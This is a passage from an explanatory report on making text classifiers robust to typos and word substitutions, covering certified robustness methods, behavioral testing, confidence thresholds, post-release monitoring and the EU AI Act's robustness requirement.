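PIXEL lost the least accuracy, but it started so far behind that it overtook BERT only on film reviews, and only at the unrealistic rate of four typos per ten words. RoBERTa, which reads tokens, was more accurate than PIXEL at every noise level on both tasks, so it was the better choice for a company that cares about correct labels.

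PIXEL was also harder to train. With 2,000 labelled film reviews, it reached 65.9% on new reviews, compared with 89.9% for BERT. With 8,000, PIXEL reached 77.9% and BERT 91.9%. On sentence pairs, nine of ten PIXEL runs succeeded at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but none did when the rate was a quarter higher. All 60 BERT runs across six learning rates succeeded.

Reading text as pixels helped with unfamiliar languages. After training on English sentence pairs, PIXEL averaged 43.5% accuracy in five other languages, compared with 37.6% for BERT and about 33% for guessing. But XLM-R, a token-based model that had been trained on many languages before fine-tuning, averaged 71.9%.

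### Proving an answer with interval bounds

The remedies so far lower the chance of an error, but none guarantees that a particular answer will stay the same under every edit in a set. Certified robustness is such a guarantee. One way to obtain it is to compute the lowest score that any allowed edit could produce.

Suppose a classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers up and labels the text "positive" if the total is above zero. The input is the review "funny but slow", and any of the three words can be replaced with a listed synonym. The table shows the range of numbers, all invented, for each word and its synonyms.

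| Word | Allowed replacements | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | amusing, hilarious | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| but | yet, though | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| slow | sluggish, unhurried | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The review has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible versions. The lowest possible total is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is above zero, so every version gets the label "positive" and nobody needs to test them individually.

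For a neural network, the program needs more steps. It first finds the lowest and highest value of each number in a word's vector across the allowed replacements. It then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. To get the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of each range with a positive weight and the high end of each range with a negative weight.

The resulting ranges always contain the true values but are often wider than necessary. Suppose two values inside the network both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The true result is always 0, but the program treats the two values as independent and computes a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer until the range is too wide to prove anything.

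Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow. They minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow. They tested this training on long film reviews, allowing up to eight similar words in place of each word, which gave the typical review about 10³¹ possible versions. The table gives the results for a small convolutional network, which reads a few neighbouring words at a time.

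| Training | Accuracy after a search for harmful synonyms | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four random altered copies of each review added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The worst-case accuracy of the network trained with interval bounds is between 74.2%, the lower limit from the certificates, and 75.0%, the upper limit from the search. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours.

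This training took two to four times as long as ordinary training and lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. On sentence pairs, the cost was smaller, from 83% to 79%. Whether the film-review classifier is worth its cost depends on how often someone attacks it. If the search altered a share a of all reviews, the two classifiers would be equally accurate when

89 × (1 − a) + 7.9 × a = 81 × (1 − a) + 75 × a

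This gives a ≈ 0.11. If an attacker altered fewer than about one review in nine, the ordinary classifier would make fewer errors overall.

Training with interval bounds also made low confidence a better warning that an answer was fragile. In 92% of the cases where the search fooled the ordinary network, the network's confidence in the correct label had been above 0.70 on the original review. For the network trained with interval bounds, the figure was 14%.

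Giving all synonyms the same vector would be simpler, but synonyms form chains, so words with very different meanings would share a vector. Jia and colleagues found that linking every word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, would merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including both "good" and "terrible".

The guarantee covers only replacements from the list, not typos, added words or deleted words. It is also hard to extend to large networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds produced no usable result for BERT because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

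### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of a message, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If that label leads the others by a large enough margin, no small edit to the message can change the result.

In one version of the idea, the program keeps each word in a copy with a probability of 20% and blanks out the rest. Suppose 85% of the copies of a customer's message get the label "billing". Changing one word can affect only the 20% of copies that still contain it. Even if all of those changed from "billing" to another label, 65% would still be labeled "billing", and the overall label would stand. Changing two words can affect the 1 − 0.8² = 36% of copies that contain at least one of them. That could leave "billing" with only 49%, so the program can't certify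 the answer against two changed words.

The program estimates the 85% from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. With 1,000 copies, the margin of error is about two percentage points, but the company has to run its classifier 1,000 times per message.

Altering the copies of a text also removes evidence the classifier could use. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, a smoothing method that swaps in random synonyms, gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%. The paper proposes a rival method and reports certified rates for it of 90.6% on Yelp reviews and 76.5% on long film reviews, both for word substitutions only.

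Xu describes a method related to smoothing that needs less computation but does not prove that the classifier is robust. It finds the words that most influence the classifier and uses a language model to replace them before classification. This made classifiers more robust without retraining.

### Proofs for typing errors

For typos, the natural measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built a classifier with a guarantee in these terms. They calculate a limit G on how much one edit can change the margin between two labels, and then

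number of edits certified = margin / G, rounded down

If the margin is 2.6 and one edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can change the label. Training keeps this limit, G, at 1 or below by dividing each layer's output by the most that the layer can magnify a change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such limits, covers the method in its discussion of language models.

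For each test set, the table shows results for the version of the classifier with the highest certified accuracy for one edit. The third column is exact because the team ran the classifier on every text one edit away.

| Test set | Accuracy, clean | Right for every single edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
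| Long film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Real or fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

Except on the long news articles, the proof fails to confirm many answers that are in fact safe, but it is fast. It took about 0.01 seconds per AG News item, while testing every possible single edit took 29 seconds, because an item can have up to 85,686 of them. Exhaustive testing gives an exact answer and works with any classifier, so a company could use it on a small sample of short messages. For two edits, there are too many texts to test.

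Limiting each layer greatly lowers accuracy on clean text. In a separate test on film-review sentences, the same small network scored 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with the limit. On AG News, the BERT classifier that Jin and colleagues attacked scored 94.2% before the attack, almost 20 points above the certified classifier.

Certified accuracy can also be misleading on its own. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried penalising a large G during training instead, one network reached a certified accuracy of 55.7% on the film-review sentences, but it gave almost every sentence the same label. The more common label is correct for 55.7% of the sentences, so a classifier that always gives that label has the same certified accuracy, since no edit can change its answer.

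The method does not cover BERT or other transformers, the networks most current text classifiers use. Their tokenizers can turn one changed character into several changed tokens, and ordinary attention has no fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change.

### Do the certified edits match what people type?

The sets of certified edits leave out many ordinary changes to text. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "paymnets" for "payments", is one of the most common typos, but it counts as two edits under Levenshtein distance, so a certificate for one edit does not cover it. At the error rate of 2.3% that Palin and colleagues measured on phones, a 250-character message would contain about six wrong characters on average, well beyond two edits. Autocorrect can replace a whole word, and a customer can add a greeting or rephrase the complaint, which may take dozens of edits.

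The same sets also include edits that should change the label. "I can now log in" is one edit away from "I can not log in", so a classifier certified for one edit on the second message must give both messages the same label. The ban on new English words would exclude this case, but the edit-distance certificate doesn't include that ban. Synonym lists have a similar weakness when the listed words differ in strength.

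Certificates are also harder to obtain for short messages, where one character makes up more of the text. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests, the film-review sentences certified for one edit averaged 127 characters, and those not certified averaged 98. The customer's message about two payments is only 41 characters long.

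## How should a classifier be tested before and during use?

No remedy prevents every error, so the shop in the earlier examples has to measure how often its classifier fails on its own customers' messages, before and after release.

### Edits that should and should not change the answer

An ordinary test set contains few negations or misspellings, so the shop should start by writing tests for them. *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of test. The table applies them to the shop.

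| Test | Example | The classifier passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I want to cancel my subscription" | it answers "cancellation" |
| Invariance | "payments" becomes "paymnets" | the label stays the same |
| Directional expectation | "Please cancel my order" becomes "Please do not cancel my order" | the score for "cancellation" falls |

Templates produce many such messages quickly. For example, filling in "I want to (cancel) my (subscription)" with three verbs and four nouns gives twelve messages. Like the flip rate, invariance and directional tests don't need correct labels. The shop should run both kinds, because a classifier that answers "billing" to everything passes every invariance test.

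In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. The table shows the share of test cases each failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Random web address or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% |
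| Place name replaced | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| Insult added, such as "You are lame" | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Negation at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |

BERT failed most of the sentences in the last row even though it scored 92.7% on its ordinary test. The commercial services gave similar results in April 2020, but those figures are too old to judge the companies' current products by.

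Sentences from one template are nearly identical, so a single weakness can cause hundreds of failures. A service with a 100% failure rate on a negation test in 2019 therefore did not necessarily misread every negation. These tests are good for finding faults but not for estimating how many customers will encounter them. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList after testing the model extensively by other means. In a second study, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who did not.

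### A random sample of real messages

To estimate how many customers will get a wrong answer, the shop needs employees to label a random sample of real messages, with the typos, abbreviations and transcription errors left in. The first few hundred messages in a file may not be representative. Ganesh and colleagues used the first 500 items of one set of airline questions, and 74.6% of those had the most common label, compared with 70.8% in the full set.

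A sample of 500 is enough to reject a bad classifier but often too small to choose between good ones. On the 500 voice-assistant requests, none of the differences in accuracy among the top five of the 41 models was statistically significant. Public benchmark scores aren't enough to choose a model either. BLOOM-7B, an older model, labelled 91.4% of the requests correctly on an easy benchmark with seven intents, but averaged only 20.8% across all the datasets.

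If few of the labelled messages contain errors, the shop can add artificial noise, preferably one kind at a time. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom fine-tuned Laya to tell real Portuguese news articles from fake ones. Typos lowered the model's accuracy by half a point, but removing punctuation lowered it by 34.3 points. Fake articles in this dataset contained more exclamation and quotation marks. This difference gave the model a shortcut that a test set from the same source could not have revealed.

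Another easy test is to give the classifier an empty message. When Brom gave Laya five possible intents and no request, it picked the correct intent 18% of the time before fine-tuning and 42% afterwards, compared with 20% for guessing. It had apparently learned from fine-tuning which intents were common. If the shop's classifier gives an empty message a confident label, it may also favour that label for short or garbled messages.

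The shop should also report accuracy separately for each language, dialect and way of entering text, since an overall score can hide poor results for one group. Some comparisons, such as those between ethnic groups, require sensitive personal data. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) lets more companies process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

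### Paired runs on the target machine

The shop should then run the same messages on the development machine and on the machine that will serve customers, and compare the results message by message. Like Kasa and colleagues, it should discard any comparison that lacks its matching reference run. Kasa and colleagues also separate settings that a company fixes once, such as the device and number format, from settings that vary with traffic, such as batch size. The shop can test the fixed settings by moving from the old setup to the new one a step at a time, and the varying settings by running each message alone and then in a full batch.

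For each pair of runs, the shop should count the changed labels and the messages that cross the confidence threshold, and record the largest change in probability. The sample should include misspelt messages and close calls, because rounding mostly changes labels with small margins. If none of 299 randomly chosen messages changes label, the shop can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain no flips less than 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495).

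### Choosing a threshold from costs

If the classifier is well calibrated, the shop can calculate its threshold from the cost of a mistake. Accepting an answer with confidence p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_error, and asking an employee costs C_review. Accepting is cheaper when

p > 1 − C_review / C_error

If sending a message to the wrong department costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.90.

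This formula works poorly when the classifier's confidence is wrong. On Portuguese requests, the released version of Laya with a threshold of 0.90 cost the equivalent of 0.99 reviews per request, almost as much as having people read every request. Temperature scaling reduced the cost to 0.79. Good calibration on one task does not guarantee good calibration on another. For example, Jev's calibration error was 0.020 on Portuguese voice-assistant requests and 0.171 on financial tweets.

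### Why the observed accuracy is too optimistic

Suppose the shop instead aims for 95% accuracy among the accepted messages. It labels 400 messages and gets these invented results.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed accuracy | Accepted messages needed to support 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 99.3% | 93 |
| 0.90 | 220 | 4 | 98.2% | 181 |
| 0.80 | 270 | 9 | 96.7% | 311 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 15 | 95.0% | not tested |
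| 0.60 | 330 | 24 | 92.7% | not tested |

The lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy reaches the 95% target is 0.70, but a threshold chosen this way will have a true accuracy below 95% on new messages about half the time. The sample only just meets the target at that threshold, and it may have contained fewer errors than usual.

A lower confidence bound corrects for this luck. It is the lowest true accuracy that could plausibly have produced results as good as those observed. The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true accuracy were 95%, the chance that n accepted messages were all correct would be 0.95^n. The chance is 0.051 for 58 messages and 0.048, just below 5%, for 59. The shop therefore needs at least 59 accepted messages without an error to support 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. If there are errors, it needs more messages, as the last column of the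 table shows. For a 99% accuracy target, the minimum without errors is 299.

Only accepted messages count towards these numbers. If a threshold accepts 60% of messages, the shop has to label about 100 to get 59 accepted ones. It also needs that many for each language or group it makes a separate promise to. Brom tried setting a threshold for each intent with about 17 labelled requests per intent and a 99% target. Thresholds based on observed accuracy missed the target in 34% to 85% of trials, and a rule based on a lower bound accepted nothing.

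### Learn then Test

Learn then Test is a procedure that applies the lower bound to a list of thresholds, ideally one fixed in advance:

1. It skips thresholds that accept too few messages to support the target even without an error.
2. It starts with the highest remaining threshold and checks whether the results support the target.
3. If they do, it moves to the next lower threshold.
4. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

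In the table, thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.80 fails, so the shop would use 0.90. Employees would then read 80 more of the 400 messages than with a threshold of 0.70 and catch 11 more errors, about one for every seven extra messages.

Brom compared two rules for choosing a threshold, observed accuracy and Learn then Test, in 190 evaluations. In each, he treated a set of labelled items as the whole population, drew thousands of samples from it, chose a threshold on each sample and checked that threshold against the full set. He counted a rule as failing if it clearly missed the target in more than 5% of the draws. Observed accuracy failed in 147 of the 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed in none.

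Learn then Test is safer partly because it accepts fewer messages, and a rule that accepts nothing cannot miss its target. For the fine-tuned versions of Laya, it accepted an average of 652 messages per 1,000, compared with 737 for the rule based on observed accuracy. For Laya as released, the figures were 89 and 277. A looser rule, which also uses a lower bound but keeps the lowest threshold that passes anywhere on the list, accepted more messages than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations. It clearly failed in one, and six were too close to judge.

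The guarantee holds only if new messages resemble the calibration sample. Brom checked the thresholds on about 3,000 new items per language from the same collection, and both rules failed in two of six cases. In one of these, the fine-tuned Laya was only one point less accurate on the new items, but its Learn then Test thresholds missed a 99% target in 30% of the draws. The shop should therefore take its calibration sample from current messages and test the chosen threshold on a later batch.

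### Monitoring the classifier after release

After release, the shop can monitor some measures without knowing the correct labels, such as the distribution of confidence scores, the share of messages assigned each label and the share that passes the threshold. It should also rerun a fixed set of messages regularly and count how many labels change. Because those messages stay the same, any difference must come from the model, the software or the machine. This check could have alerted Perspective's users to unannounced updates.

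The shop first needs to know how often Jev's decisions change without an update. When Brom sent Jev the same questions three times, its decision stayed the same for 99.3% of them. Versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev agreed on 98.6% of the Portuguese requests and 99.1% of the English ones, so some of the differences between versions may be ordinary variation. Storing the model version, label list and probabilities with each message makes such changes easier to trace.

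A fixed test set can't detect changes in what customers write, so the shop also needs to label new messages. Employees already read the messages below the confidence threshold, but they never see errors the classifier makes with high confidence. The shop therefore also has to check a random sample of the accepted messages.

That sample must be large enough to reveal a problem. Brom audited 5% of the accepted messages, or about 25 in every 500. If accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, a sample of 25 would still contain at most one error about 27% of the time. The shop could audit more messages or combine the results of several weeks, but if it combined them it would notice a drop later.

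### When customers' messages change

Brom used Laya and streams of 9,000 requests to test several responses to changing traffic. Partway through each stream, he introduced one of three changes: topics missing from the training data, a switch from Portuguese to English, or a swap of labels between intents. For the 500-request periods after the change, the table shows the share in which accuracy on accepted requests was below 95%.

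| Response | New topics | New language | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 3% | 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 26% | 62% |
| Retrain when audited errors suggest a problem | 86% | 0% | 93% |
| Set the threshold again in every period, with Learn then Test | 37% | 0% | 21% |

The switch to English did almost no harm, so there was little to repair. For the other two changes, resetting the threshold worked much better than retraining, but people had to label 302 and 572 of every 1,000 requests, compared with 110 and 133 for retraining in response to audited errors. If one error counts as much as ten reviews, resetting the threshold was still better overall.

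Brom had planned to test whether retraining in response to audited errors would beat the best alternative from his earlier tuning runs, and it did not. He later added a comparison with resetting the threshold, which is weaker evidence because he had not planned it. Even resetting the threshold missed the target in more than a third of the periods after new topics appeared. After such a large change, the shop should consider sending all messages to employees until it has a better model.

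Resetting the threshold also helped with typing errors. In another stream, the share of misspelt requests rose and fell every 2,000 requests. With regular retraining, accuracy was below the target in 44% of periods, compared with about 1% when Learn then Test reset the threshold each time. People had to label about a third of the requests.

### The legal requirement in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications or classifying emergency calls, and some systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A classifier that only routes a shop's messages to the right department would probably not be high-risk.

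The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The systems should also be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, and have protection against attacks, including adversarial examples, the legal text's term for worst-case edits.

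These duties do not apply yet. According to the copy of the official text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Originally, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. In the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union cite delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

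Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum flip rate, so a company has to justify its own choice of an "appropriate" level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.
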